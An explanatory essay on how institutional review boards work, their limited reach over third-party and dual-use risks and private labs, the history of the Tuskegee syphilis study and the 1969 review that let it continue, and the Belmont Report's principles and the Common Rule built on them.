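# Institutional ethics review, dangerous research and private laboratories

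## What ethics review boards do and what counts as dangerous research

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve a study on human beings before it starts. The board can also demand changes, refuse permission, or withdraw permission later. Many other countries call the same body a research ethics committee. The United States has about 2,300 of these boards, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hospitals run boards too, and some boards are businesses that review other organizations' studies for a fee.

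American institutional review boards (IRBs) took their present form in the 1970s, after scandals over the treatment of research subjects. People still disagree about how well the boards have prevented such abuse since then. A newer dispute is whether anything like an IRB could restrain a private laboratory whose work endangers the public, such as a company that alters viruses or one that tests whether its AI can break into computers.

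### One study, from protocol to suspension

A hospital team that wants to test a new blood-pressure drug on two hundred volunteers first writes a protocol, a study plan that covers who will take part, what will happen to them, for how long, and what could go wrong. The team sends the board this protocol and the consent form that the volunteers will sign. Informed consent means agreeing freely after hearing the study's purpose, its risks and the alternatives.

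For most government-funded research, the procedure described below comes from a federal regulation called the Common Rule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes a readable version, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, a page of the government's online code of regulations, shows that the rule was still in force in June 2026.

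How much scrutiny a study gets depends mostly on its risk. Exempt projects include many anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom research and taste tests of wholesome food. A study with no more than minimal risk (roughly, the risk of daily life or a routine check-up) can get expedited review if it falls into a category on an official list. The board's chair or one experienced member then reviews it without a meeting. That reviewer can approve the study, but only the full board can reject it.

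A trial of a new drug would normally go to the full board, which has at least five members. They must include at least one scientist, at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in the study may answer the board's questions but takes no other part. Outside experts can advise but not vote. To approve the trial, a majority of the members present must find that the researchers have kept the risks to volunteers as low as a sound design allows, and that those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge. They must also find the selection of volunteers fair and the arrangements for consent adequate.

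Review boards often ask for changes to a study before approving it. *Research Ethics From the Inside*, a memoir in Issues in Science and Technology by someone who chaired a consulting firm's in-house board, describes one such case. The firm was about to run telephone surveys on violence between partners, and the board worried that the violent partner might be listening. So the researchers added a question, right after consent, asking whether it was a safe time to talk or whether the interviewer should call back.

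The hospital's managers can block a study that the board has approved. They cannot revive one that it has turned down.

Once the trial is running, the researchers need the board's agreement for any change to the plan, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a volunteer. They must promptly report unexpected problems. The board reviews a trial like this at least once a year, normally until only data analysis remains. If volunteers develop unexpected liver damage, the board can suspend or end its approval, and must give its reasons.

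Once a study is under way, nearly everything the board knows about it comes from the researchers it supervises. The records a board must keep reflect this, since they are mostly research proposals, consent forms, investigators' progress reports, injury reports and letters. A board has the authority to observe the research or send someone else to observe it, but boards seldom do. The Common Rule requires each board to have a procedure for deciding which projects need confirmation, from a source other than the investigators, that nobody has made material changes to the plan. For all other projects, the board can rely on the investigators' word. It is therefore hard for a board to catch a researcher who quietly departs from the protocol.

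### Harm to volunteers and harm to everyone else

Research can injure people outside the study, which is called third-party harm. If a blood-pressure drug damages a trial volunteer's liver, the person harmed had the chance to read about the risks and refuse. But if researchers deliberately infect volunteers with Zika to test a vaccine, a volunteer could pass the virus to a sexual partner who never consented and may not know the trial exists. HHS notes that research on preventing infections such as HIV and Zika commonly carries a risk of third-party harm.

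Third-party harm can also be far larger than one infection. A laboratory might accidentally let a virus escape, or the research might go to plan and somebody else might use the published results to do damage. Research that has a legitimate purpose but could be misused in this way is called dual-use research. Escapes and misuse can both result from research that involves no human volunteers, and they are the dangers people usually have in mind when they ask who should control dangerous research.

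Regulators designed IRBs to protect research volunteers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has its own parallel rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, states in eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* that the primary purpose of review is to protect the rights and welfare of human subjects. The boards favor making consent forms more candid, which helps volunteers decide whether to enroll but does not protect their neighbors.

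The Common Rule takes some account of outsiders, since researchers must report unexpected problems "involving risks to subjects or others." But the risk test for approval covers only subjects, and the stated grounds for suspension are a breach of the board's requirements and unexpected serious harm to subjects. So a board could learn that a trial had infected a volunteer's husband and, if the researchers had kept to the plan, find no express ground for stopping it. A determined board would probably find a way, for instance by adding a requirement at the yearly review. HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a statement on this gap, lists bystanders, whole communities and research staff among the people a study can hurt.

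Boards have even less power over the misuse of results. Under both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it weighs. Both texts give effects on public policy as an example. There is a sensible case for the restriction, because five people at a hospital are poorly placed to predict how others will use a finding, and a board that was free to try could block any study whose conclusions it disliked. Unfortunately, the same wording also seems to stop a board from weighing the risk that someone will misuse a published method for making a virus more contagious.

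A commentator named Chapman points out in a trade-press article by Stacey Kusterbeck that consent forms must disclose the benefits a study may bring to other people but need not disclose the risks to them. That made some sense when volunteers bore nearly all the risk and society benefited later, as in an early drug trial, but it makes much less sense for a study that could start an outbreak.

Ethicists have argued for years about whether IRBs should also protect people other than research participants. *Third-Party Risks in Research* gives genetic research as an example of work that can put whole groups at risk. *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* argues that boards should take on this role because they are in the best position to signal to researchers and sponsors that bystanders matter. It adds that in some cases a board need only certify that another institution, such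 as a drug regulator, has dealt with the risk. This modest proposal looks workable where such an institution exists. Genetically modified organisms, for example, are often covered by biosafety committees that check containment. But HHS's *Exploratory Workshop Agenda* (2021) acknowledged that there was no accepted structure for a collective effort to protect third parties in general.

### Three ways to make review compulsory

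Ethics review doesn't affect a laboratory that never has to apply to a board. The law can require a laboratory to apply as a condition of funding, as a condition of selling a product, or under a general rule that binds everybody.

The Common Rule is mainly a condition of federal funding. An institution that wants a federal grant for research on people gives a written assurance that it will follow the rule and certifies that a board has approved the study. If it then fails to follow the rule, the agency can suspend or end the funding. A serious failure to protect subjects can also count against later applications to the agency, even if it happened in research that no federal rule covered.

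A laboratory funded by investors or its own sales has given no such assurance and has no grant to lose. Some firms still volunteer for review. The consulting firm in the Issues in Science and Technology memoir earned most of its revenue from federal contracts, and it eventually promised to have its board review all its research on people, whoever funded it. The former chair adds that partner organizations and journals now tend to want proof of approval, though a company that doesn't plan to publish its results can ignore the journals.

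Drug companies have a separate reason to seek ethics review, whoever funds their research. A trial that needs the FDA's permission cannot lawfully begin until a board has approved it. The agency may also refuse to consider data from a trial that no board reviewed, which could make the trial worthless to a company seeking approval to sell a drug. These rules give the government strong leverage over the pharmaceutical industry, but not over firms whose products fall outside the FDA's authority, such as ordinary social networks. Even for drug companies, the requirement applies late in the research process, because it covers only experiments that involve a regulated product and at least one human subject. Laboratory studies without people are excluded, so a biotechnology firm could alter viruses in its own building for years without review by an IRB.

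HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a plan to speed up American drug trials, describes the boards as overseeing research on people that the federal government funds or the FDA regulates. Private research that meets neither condition is outside the federal system.

A general law could close that gap, since it would apply whatever the source of the money and whatever the product. The Common Rule would allow such a law because it does not displace state, local, tribal or foreign laws that give research subjects additional protection. But a law about research on human subjects would still not cover a virus laboratory with no volunteers, or a laboratory in another country. Companies can move abroad, and HHS is plainly worried that they already are. In its 2026 plan, HHS complains that board approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can add up to 13 months before an American trial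 enrolls its first patient, while Australia and China attract early trials with faster procedures.

### Five questions for any system of review

A review system can look impressive on paper and still have little effect on the work that matters. Five questions help to find out, whether the work is a syphilis study or a test of an AI model:

1. Who must submit?
2. Which harms may the board weigh?
3. What can it see?
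4. Can it stop the work?
5. What happens to those who ignore it?

Each question needs its own answer, because a board can do well on most of them and still fail to prevent a flawed study. This may have happened to the consulting firm's board after a court ordered a study of people whose water supply a manufacturer had contaminated with a carcinogen. The results would guide their compensation. By the former chair's account, the manufacturer's lawyers hired the firm and wrote specifications that would dramatically understate the health effects. The board reviewed the project and saw the flaw. It interpreted its remit broadly, considering the money that the whole affected community stood to lose, including people who would never take part in the study. It pressed for a stronger design, and the client canceled the contract. The chair suspects that the client then found another contractor to run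 the study as written, which the board had no power to prevent because its authority covered only its own company.

The FDA can impose escalating penalties on review boards that ignore the rules. It can send a board a letter demanding corrections and, until the board makes them, require it to withhold approval from new studies or stop current studies from enrolling new volunteers. Eventually, it can disqualify the board, and it will then not permit new trials under that board's review. The FDA can also take court action.

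A board's chance of being inspected in any given year is small. GAO found that the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections of boards a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. The Office for Human Research Protections, the HHS office that oversees boards under the Common Rule, aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would take 575 years to inspect each of the country's 2,300 boards once. GAO asked both agencies to work out whether they were inspecting enough boards, and in December 2025 HHS replied that staff cuts at the office would affect its progress in doing so.

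## The Tuskegee syphilis study and the committees that let it continue

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording the effects of untreated syphilis on Black men in Macon County, Alabama. The study lasted forty years, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Service, later took it over. The CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline* lists 399 men with the disease and 201 without it at the start. About 624 men took part over the years, according to a 2022 report that the historian Susan Reverby wrote for the Milbank Memorial Fund, a foundation that had supported the study.

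A committee reviewed the Tuskegee study in 1969 and chose to let it continue. The scandal that broke in 1972 helped to produce today's review boards, but the 1969 decision suggests that such a board might not have stopped the study.

### Forty years without treatment

Around 1930, the Public Health Service surveyed six Southern counties for syphilis and found the highest rate in Macon County. It concluded that mass treatment was feasible, but after the crash of 1929 nobody paid for it. Taliaferro Clark, who ran the Service's venereal disease division, then saw a "ready-made situation" for observing untreated men. This account comes from *Racism and Research* (Brandt, 1978), a history based largely on the officials' letters in the National Archives.

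Clark planned to spend six months on the work. He apparently never wrote a protocol, and the federal panel that later investigated the study found no sign of one.

In 1932, doctors could treat syphilis with a long and toxic course of arsenic compounds and bismuth. The men had latent syphilis, the stage in which symptoms disappear, and textbooks recommended treatment even at that stage. According to a 1933 textbook by J. E. Moore, a leading specialist, treatment cut the chance of progression, relapse or death from 25–30 percent to about 5 percent. The Service's doctors assumed that poor Black men would never seek treatment anyway. They learned almost at once that this was wrong, because the men came in only when offered treatment.

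The doctors pretended to treat the men. They told them that they had "bad blood," a local term for several ailments, and gave most of them a mercury ointment that did nothing. When the doctors wanted to do spinal taps, which were painful and purely diagnostic, they sent the men a letter announcing a "last chance for special free treatment." In 1933 the Public Health Service decided to follow the men until death and examine their bodies. O. C. Wenger, one of the doctors, wrote, "We have no further interest in these patients until they die." From 1935 the Milbank Memorial Fund paid about $50 per man toward burial, which helped persuade families to allow autopsies. A nurse, Eunice Rivers, kept in touch with the men for decades and gave them aspirin and tonic.

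The Public Health Service also kept others from treating the men in the study. In 1934 its doctors asked Black physicians in the county not to treat them. In the early 1940s the Army called up some of the men, found syphilis in their blood and ordered them to start treatment. The Service gave the draft board a list of 256 men to exempt from that order, and the board agreed.

Penicillin should have ended the study, but the Service never offered it to the men. The CDC now says it became the preferred treatment in 1943, while the federal panel estimated that the public could not readily get it until 1952 or 1953. By 1952, almost 30 percent of the men had obtained some penicillin, usually from doctors outside the study, but only 7.5 percent had received an adequate dose. Raymond Vonderlehr, who had recruited the first subjects, wrote to a colleague that he hoped antibiotics had not "interfered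 too much with this project."

Nobody knows how many men the disease killed. According to Brandt, at least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died directly of advanced syphilis. His figures rest on a 1955 paper by the Service's researchers, who estimated that about 30 percent of the untreated men would die that way, or about 120 of the original 399. In 1969 the CDC reviewed the records of 276 men with syphilis and counted only seven such deaths. But another 154 had died of heart failure, and untreated syphilis can damage the heart.

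According to what Medical Independent (2023) calls official figures, 128 men died of syphilis or its complications, 40 wives were infected and 19 children were born with the disease. The 128 looks like the sum of two older numbers, 28 and 100, and is probably less reliable than its precision suggests. The wives and children were third parties, harmed by a study they had never enrolled in. In 1975 the government added them to the health program it had set up for the survivors.

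### Published papers and unanswered letters

The researchers published their results openly, with a paper every four to six years from 1936. In the first, only 16 percent of the men with syphilis showed no sign of illness, against 61 percent of the controls. Ten years later, the share of infected men who had died was nearly twice that of the controls. In 1950 Wenger told a seminar that "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives," and concluded that the Service owed it to the dead to make the study as good as possible.

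Irwin Schatz, a Detroit heart specialist four years out of medical school, was one of the few readers who objected. He had come across a paper on the study in a December 1964 medical journal. His letter to the lead author is dated 11 June 1965 in the National Library of Medicine's catalog entry, *M38-10*. In three sentences, Schatz said he was "utterly astounded" that doctors would leave a potentially fatal disease untreated when they had an effective therapy, and he urged the Service to re-examine its moral judgment.

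Anne Yobs of the CDC, a co-author of the paper, passed Schatz's letter to her superiors with a memo in which she said it was the first of its kind and added, "I do not plan to answer this letter." Portside's *Irwin Schatz, 83, Rare Critic of Tuskegee Study, Is Dead* quotes both documents. Schatz never got a reply, as he recalled in Civil Beat's *Hawaii Dr. Irwin Schatz Stand Against Racism Resonates Decades Later* (2013), and he let the matter drop. CDC officials discussed the study the year Schatz wrote, and the minutes state that the "racial issue was mentioned briefly" and "will not affect the study."

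Peter Buxtun worked for the Public Health Service in San Francisco, tracing people with syphilis and persuading them to get tested. In the coffee room, he heard that an Alabama doctor had given penicillin to a visibly insane patient and had angered officials by treating one of their subjects. Buxtun asked the CDC for its files on the study, and it sent him an envelope full of them. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* describes what followed.

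In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, the head of the venereal disease branch, asking whether anyone had told the men what the study was for. Brown drafted a reply saying that the men were volunteers, "completely free to leave the study at any time," but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 he instead summoned Buxtun to Atlanta, where John Cutler, a senior official who had worked on the study, berated him and insisted that the sharecroppers were volunteers. Buxtun responded by reading aloud an admission from one of Cutler's own reports that the men would not have cooperated without the burial money.

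He wrote to Brown again in November 1968, a few months after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr., and warned that a study whose subjects were all Black was "political dynamite." Brown did not answer this letter either, but within three months the CDC had called a meeting of outside experts.

### A review policy for other people's research

By then the Public Health Service had been requiring ethics review from other institutions for three years. In February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, ordered that a committee of the investigator's colleagues approve any research on people that the Service funded at outside institutions. The committee had to independently assess the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. The order did not apply to the Tuskegee study because the Service's own staff ran it.

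In 1967 the Service extended committee review to its in-house research. Outside institutions had to keep reviewing projects after approving them, but in-house committees did not have to and relied on investigators to report significant changes or problems. The Tuskegee study, which had begun in 1932, therefore never came up for approval. In *Report on Charge III*, the research policy part of the federal panel's 1973 findings, Katz, Brown and colleagues blame this omission for the long neglect of the study.

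The in-house rules were stricter in one respect. They required researchers to protect the health and safety of people other than the subject if the research endangered them. The policy for outside grants did not address this danger. The Service therefore had a rule that could have helped the men's wives, but no procedure for applying it to a study already under way.

### Three hours in February 1969

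The experts met in Atlanta on February 6, 1969, from 1:00 to 4:10 p.m. The study's investigators had asked for the review, which no policy required. The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973) lists everyone who attended.

The committee had five members. Gene Stollerman chaired the department of medicine at the University of Tennessee, and Johannes Ipsen was a professor of community medicine at the University of Pennsylvania. Ira Myers was Alabama's state health officer. J. Lawton Smith taught ophthalmology at the University of Miami. Clyde Kaiser came from the Milbank Memorial Fund, which had helped pay for the burials. None of them was a lawyer or came from Macon County. Eleven CDC employees sat in, including the agency's director and Brown. Sidney Olansky, who had co-written two of the study's papers in the 1950s, also attended as an expert.

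The CDC asked the committee whether to end the study or continue it. The members heard how it had begun, whether the men could still be reached, and how the survivors were faring. They heard that syphilis had been the primary cause of only seven deaths. They discussed what researchers might still learn from the study, such as how blood-test results related to illness. They also discussed treating everyone, but the meeting summary lists a medical objection. Treatment can set off a violent response called a Herxheimer reaction, which might harm or even kill men whose hearts or nerves syphilis had already damaged.

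The committee members agreed that nobody would ever repeat such a study, that it could still yield medical facts, and that the men should get treatment only if they showed signs of active disease. They also wanted the Public Health Service to build closer ties with the county's health department and medical society to secure their cooperation.

Jay Katz, a physician at Yale Law School who sat on the federal panel, read a longer transcript of the meeting and described it in *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I*. One of the five committee members, whom Katz does not name, dissented and insisted repeatedly that the doctors had a moral obligation to treat these patients. The others were partly worried about bad publicity, and seemed reassured that with good relations with local doctors "there would be no need to answer criticism." Smith gave a different reason for continuing, telling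 his colleagues, "You will never have another study like this," and urging them to "take advantage of it."

The fear of a Herxheimer reaction was a reasonable ground for treating some of the men cautiously, but not for withholding the facts from all of them. Katz made much the same point about the whole medical controversy when he noted that, however well or badly the drugs worked, nobody had told the men about them. The summary, as the panel reproduced it, contains no mention of consent.

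The CDC approached the county medical society that spring. According to an old CDC timeline in the University of South Florida's *The Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, local medical societies officially backed the study's continuation. But the society's secretary at the time, S. H. Settler, said that nobody had asked for its approval and that he did not recall any talk of treatment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foster Nomination Is Hit by Flap Over Syphilis Study*. Another doctor, Luther McRae, remembered that a colleague at the meeting looked dismayed by what he heard but did not object. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the minutes, which might have settled the matter, had been lost or destroyed.

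Doubts grew inside the CDC afterwards. In 1970 Yobs, who had declined to answer Schatz five years earlier, sent a memo on how to end the study in an orderly way to either the agency's director or the head of its venereal disease branch. A colleague, Arnold Schroeter, did the same. James Lucas, the branch's assistant chief, said of the science that "nothing learned will prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis." He still recommended continuing the study unchanged, and the CDC did so.

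### The newspapers and the federal panel

Buxtun had left the Service for law school by then, but he kept telling journalists about the study. One told him to stop talking about it. In 1972 he showed his documents to Edith Lederer, a new reporter at the Associated Press. Her bureau chief wanted someone more experienced to write the story, so Lederer passed the documents to Jean Heller, who did investigative work for the agency in Washington. Heller's story came out on July 25, 1972. Seventy-four of the infected men were then alive, and the researchers were still collecting data and performing autopsies.

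In August the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), the forerunner of HHS, appointed a panel of nine people from medicine, law, religion, labor and other fields, five of them Black. In October the panel advised HEW to stop the study, and HEW announced its end a month later. Officials had rejected Buxtun's objections for about six years but reversed their decision after less than four months of publicity. In 1974 the government settled a lawsuit by the men and their families for $10 million.

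The panel judged the study ethically unjustified from the start because it found no evidence that the men had given informed consent. It also judged the long-term study scientifically unsound. The researchers had no protocol and no standard way of examining the men, many of the "untreated" subjects had received some treatment, and the researchers moved controls who caught syphilis into the infected group. The men should have been given penicillin by 1953 at the latest. The panel thought the 1969 committee was too narrowly medical and that an afternoon was too short to consider the issues.

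Brandt finds these conclusions too gentle. The men believed that government doctors were treating them, but the panel had not consulted the letters in the National Archives, and its report leaves the impression that they volunteered for a study without knowing enough about it. Katz was more accurate in his separate statement, which said that the researchers had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men.

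The panel's boldest proposal was a National Human Investigation Board, a permanent agency independent of HEW. The panel did not trust a department that ran and paid for so much research to police that research impartially. The board would write detailed rules, hear appeals, order spot checks on studies in progress, and set up insurance to compensate injured subjects regardless of fault. It would also publish important decisions so that committees could learn from one another, as courts do. It would govern all research that the federal government conducted or funded. Ideally it would govern private research too, but the panel was unsure that Congress had the power to arrange this and left the question to others.

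Local committees would continue under the board, but with fewer outsiders. Katz and colleagues wanted lay people to help write the rules and judge how they worked in practice, while researchers' professional peers did most of the protocol review. A separate local group that included lay people would advise subjects who were unsure whether to take part.

Senator Hubert Humphrey had already introduced a bill for a similar board, with five members appointed by the president and the power to seek court orders against experiments. Congress created neither that board nor the single authority over public and private research that the panel had hoped for. Instead, the National Research Act of 1974 set up a temporary advisory commission, which later wrote the Belmont Report, and local committees continued to decide on individual studies.

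### Would a review board have stopped it?

A board under today's Common Rule would have had several advantages over the 1969 committee. It would have needed a non-scientist and a member with no other tie to the institution. Kaiser would probably have had to stand aside because of his employer's part in the study. The Service would have had to state its intentions in a written protocol. The board would also have had to review the study every year, so the question of penicillin would have come up repeatedly through the 1950s.

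The consent requirement would have mattered most. To get honest consent in 1955, the doctors would have had to tell each man that he had syphilis, that penicillin was the recommended treatment, and that they did not intend to give it to him. Few men would probably have agreed. The researchers knew this. In the 1930s Vonderlehr wrote that he wanted to keep the main purpose of the work from the men, and that the experiment would probably collapse if the clinics stopped before it was finished. The study depended on deceiving the men, so a board that required honest consent would have ended it without having to weigh risks against benefits.

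That argument assumes a board willing to insist. In 1932 the Service consulted Moore, the obvious expert, whose textbook urged doctors to treat latent syphilis. Yet he called the proposed study one of "immense value," because he believed that syphilis in Black patients was almost a different disease. A board of his colleagues would very likely have approved it. Local members might not have helped much either, since the county's health board, the draft board and the hospital of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, all cooperated. Some of the Black staff who assisted did not know what they were part of. Joshua Williams, a hospital intern who helped to take blood in 1932, told the panel that he had thought the work was a service for local people.

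By 1969 attitudes had changed, but perhaps not enough. Reverby doubts that Schatz would have achieved anything by persisting, because the researchers "really didn't think they were doing anything wrong." The rules of the day also left room for evasion, because they relaxed the requirement for written consent from some vulnerable groups in studies "of an observational nature." Katz and colleagues asked whether Tuskegee, which the Service had always regarded as a "study in nature," would have counted as one.

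A modern board would probably have stopped the study in 1969 if it had known the facts. But boards get most of their information from the investigators, and both Brown and Cutler were ready to describe the men as volunteers. Even the federal panel, which had lay members and several months to investigate a national scandal, did not find the letter that had offered the men spinal taps as "special free treatment." Brandt later found it in the National Archives.

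## The Belmont Report and the federal rules built on it

The National Research Act became law on July 12, 1974, two years after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study. It required any institution that wanted Public Health Service money for research on people to show that it had a board to review such research, which the Act called an institutional review board. The Act also created a temporary National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to identify the ethical principles that should govern this work. The boards operated for nearly five years before they received an official statement of those principles.

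Five of the commission's eleven members were physicians or scientists. The rest were three lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission was far more varied than the committee that had kept the Tuskegee study going in 1969. Its members met monthly for nearly four years and also spent four days in discussion at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center in February 1976. The staff list in the *Belmont Report*, as published in the Federal Register, includes two philosophers, Tom Beauchamp and Stephen Toulmin.

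*The Belmont Report*, the commission's statement of principles, came out on April 18, 1979. Existing codes of research ethics, beginning with the Nuremberg Code for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, were lists of rules. The commissioners thought that rules can conflict and are often hard to apply to cases their writers did not foresee. They wanted to supply broader principles that people could use to write, criticize and interpret rules. Unlike most of the commission's other reports, *The Belmont Report* proposed no specific administrative action. The commission asked the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to adopt the whole text as policy.

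### Where treatment ends and research begins

The commission first had to say which activities need review. It defined practice as treatment designed solely to help a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. It defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge," meaning knowledge that applies beyond the people studied. A doctor who doubles one patient's dose because nothing else has worked is practicing medicine. If she doubles the dose for fifty patients and compares them with fifty others to learn which dose is better, she is doing research. Many activities are both, and the commission's rule was that an activity with any element of research needs review.

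This test depends on what the activity is for, not how dangerous it is. A surgeon who tries a drastic new operation on a dying patient may impose far more risk than a psychologist with a questionnaire, but only the psychologist is doing research. The commission recognized this problem and said that doctors should turn radically new procedures into formal research at an early stage. It left it to medical practice committees to insist on this.

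The Common Rule still defines research by its aim of producing generalizable knowledge, so an organization that experiments on people only to improve its own operations can argue that it is not doing research. The commission also declined, in a footnote, to set any policy for social experiments because their problems might differ substantially from those of medical and behavioral research. It suggested that a successor body take up the question.

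### Three principles and one drug trial

Suppose the hospital testing a blood-pressure drug on two hundred volunteers plans to give half of them the new drug and half an established one. Each of the commission's three principles raises different questions about this trial.

Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to, such as young children. This principle leads to informed consent, which the commission divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It rejected the standard of giving people whatever information doctors customarily give, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. It also doubted the standard of what a reasonable patient would want to know, because a volunteer takes on risks that her own care does not require and may want to know considerably more than a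 patient would. The commission suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know.

In the blood-pressure trial, the reasonable volunteer would want to know that an effective drug already exists, that she can take it without joining, and that chance will decide which pill she gets. The researchers may decline to tell her which one she is taking if knowing would spoil the comparison, but they may never hide a risk to get someone to take part. The commission allowed incomplete disclosure only where the study needs it, any undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan to debrief people when appropriate.

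Researchers must also make sure that the subject has understood what she was told, and this duty increases with the risk. Her agreement must be free of coercion, which the commission defined as a threat of harm, and of undue influence, which is an excessive or improper offer. A cardiologist coerces patients by hinting that they will wait longer for their next appointment if they refuse to take part. Undue influence is harder to identify, because a payment that most people could easily turn down may be very hard to refuse for somebody who is behind on the rent.

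The commission defined beneficence as an obligation to avoid harm, increase possible benefits and reduce possible harms. This principle requires a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. The board would ask whether the trial needs human volunteers at all, and whether the researchers could make it safer by excluding people with weak livers or by testing everyone's blood every week. It would then judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The board has to consider both the probability and the severity of each harm, so it must compare a small chance of liver failure with a large chance of headaches. The commission admitted that "balancing" risks and benefits is a metaphor and that boards can rarely put numbers on either. It asked boards to be thorough and to check the researchers' estimates against known facts and other studies.

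Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission noted that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, researchers experimented largely on poor patients in hospital wards, while better care went mainly to private patients. It also called the Tuskegee study unjust because it used poor Black men in the rural South to study syphilis, a disease not confined to them. Justice therefore requires fair selection of subjects. If the hospital recruits all two hundred volunteers at its free clinic because those patients are easy to reach, and the new drug will cost more than they can afford, the trial is unfair even if they all gave valid consent. It is also unfair for doctors to reserve places in a promising trial for patients they like.

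The commission conceded that a board has limited power to ensure justice. Even if every hospital chose fairly among its own patients, the burden of research could still fall mostly on the poor, because of who uses which hospital. A board that sees only one institution's protocols has no good way to detect this.

### The missing order of priority

The commission did not rank its principles, and it said that they "cannot always be applied so as to resolve beyond dispute" particular problems. In 1990 the philosophers Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that such principles work as a checklist of things to consider and do not determine what to do when two of them conflict. On this view, two boards can both follow the method correctly even if one cites beneficence to approve a study and the other cites respect to reject it.

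I would expect a ranking to help, but the commission's own hard cases suggest that it often would not.

In both cases, a single principle conflicts with itself. Respect for persons seems to require letting prisoners volunteer for research, but also protecting them from prison pressures that might make them volunteer. Beneficence counts against exposing a child to real risk in a study that will not help that child, but also in favor of studies that will help many children later. Ranking respect for persons above beneficence, or the reverse, would therefore settle neither case.

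A strict ranking could also produce bad results. If consent always came first, nobody could study treatments for unconscious patients. If benefit always came first, a researcher could defend deceiving a few hundred people by pointing to the millions who might gain. The commission did set some fixed limits. It ruled out brutal or inhumane treatment whatever the benefit, and it allowed the interests of others to justify risks only if the subjects' rights were protected.

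Toulmin drew a different lesson from his time with the commission. In his 1981 essay *The Tyranny of Principles*, he recalled that the commissioners usually agreed about particular cases and began to disagree when they explained their reasons. This suggests that boards can work well without a ranking of principles, by comparing each new study with earlier ones. But this method suits courts better than IRBs, because courts publish their decisions and boards keep most of theirs private, even though the Tuskegee panel proposed publishing the important ones. A board facing an unfamiliar kind of study therefore has few precedents to reason from.

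### From principles to approval criteria

The department had issued its first regulations on human research in 1974. HHS rewrote them in 1981, after the Belmont Report, and in 1991 fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the same core text, which is why people call it the Common Rule. The Central Intelligence Agency also follows the HHS rules, under a 1981 presidential order, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2015). The HHS rules have additional sections for research on pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, on prisoners, and on children.

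The board's approval criteria correspond closely to the three principles:

| Principle | Procedure in the Belmont Report | What the board must find under the Common Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | Researchers will seek and document consent and protect privacy, with extra safeguards for people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence |
| Beneficence | Assessment of risks and benefits | A sound design minimizes risks to subjects, the remaining risks are reasonable, and researchers will monitor the data for safety where appropriate |
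| Justice | Fair selection of subjects | The selection of subjects is equitable, given the purpose and setting of the study |

The Common Rule deals with the ranking problem by requiring a study to meet every criterion, so a board cannot approve a trial with defective consent, no matter how high its scientific value. However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that a board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without the waiver. So boards do weigh consent against the value of research, but only when the study poses little risk to subjects.

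The text hardly changed between 1991 and 2017. By then much medical research had moved from examining patients to analyzing their records and stored tissue. HHS spent more than five years on a revision, and its 2015 draft drew criticism from opposite sides. The consumer group Public Citizen called it a "mixed bag" in *HHS Proposal Leaves Many Human Subjects at Risk*. Heather Pierce of the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, objected that some changes would greatly increase paperwork without a matching gain in protection. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, urged HHS to withdraw the draft and called for a new national commission to consider whether the existing ethical principles were still the right ones.

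HHS and the other agencies went ahead and published the final rule, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the Federal Register on January 19, 2017. Officials call it the 2018 rule, although they postponed the general compliance deadline to January 2019. The rule exempted more low-risk studies from ordinary review and ended mandatory yearly review for some others. Kusterbeck reports that these included studies that had passed expedited review and those that had reached data analysis.

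The 2018 rule also lets people give "broad consent" to future research on their identifiable samples and records, without knowing what each study will be. The rule still does not cover samples and records that researchers cannot readily link to a person. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI is making it easier to identify the people these came from. The rule requires regulators to re-examine every four years what counts as identifiable. The Service suggests that Congress may want to consider whether the protections are adequate when companies or universities use personal data to develop AI.

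### Why boards should not judge what the knowledge will do

The Belmont Report does consider third parties, so critics are too harsh when they complain, as they often do, that its principles ignore them. The commission wrote that research can affect subjects' families and "society at large," and that respecting people's choices does not extend to choices clearly detrimental to others. But none of the report's three procedures protects outsiders. Consent and fair selection are for subjects, and the commission described the board's task in assessing risk as deciding whether the risks to subjects are justified.

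HHS made the restriction explicit in 1981 by instructing boards not to count the "long-range effects" of applying new knowledge among a study's risks, and the clause is still in force. The Belmont Report supplies part of the rationale. It makes investigators and their institutions responsible for considering the risks of a particular project, and "members of the larger society" responsible for recognizing the longer-term risks and benefits of new knowledge in general.

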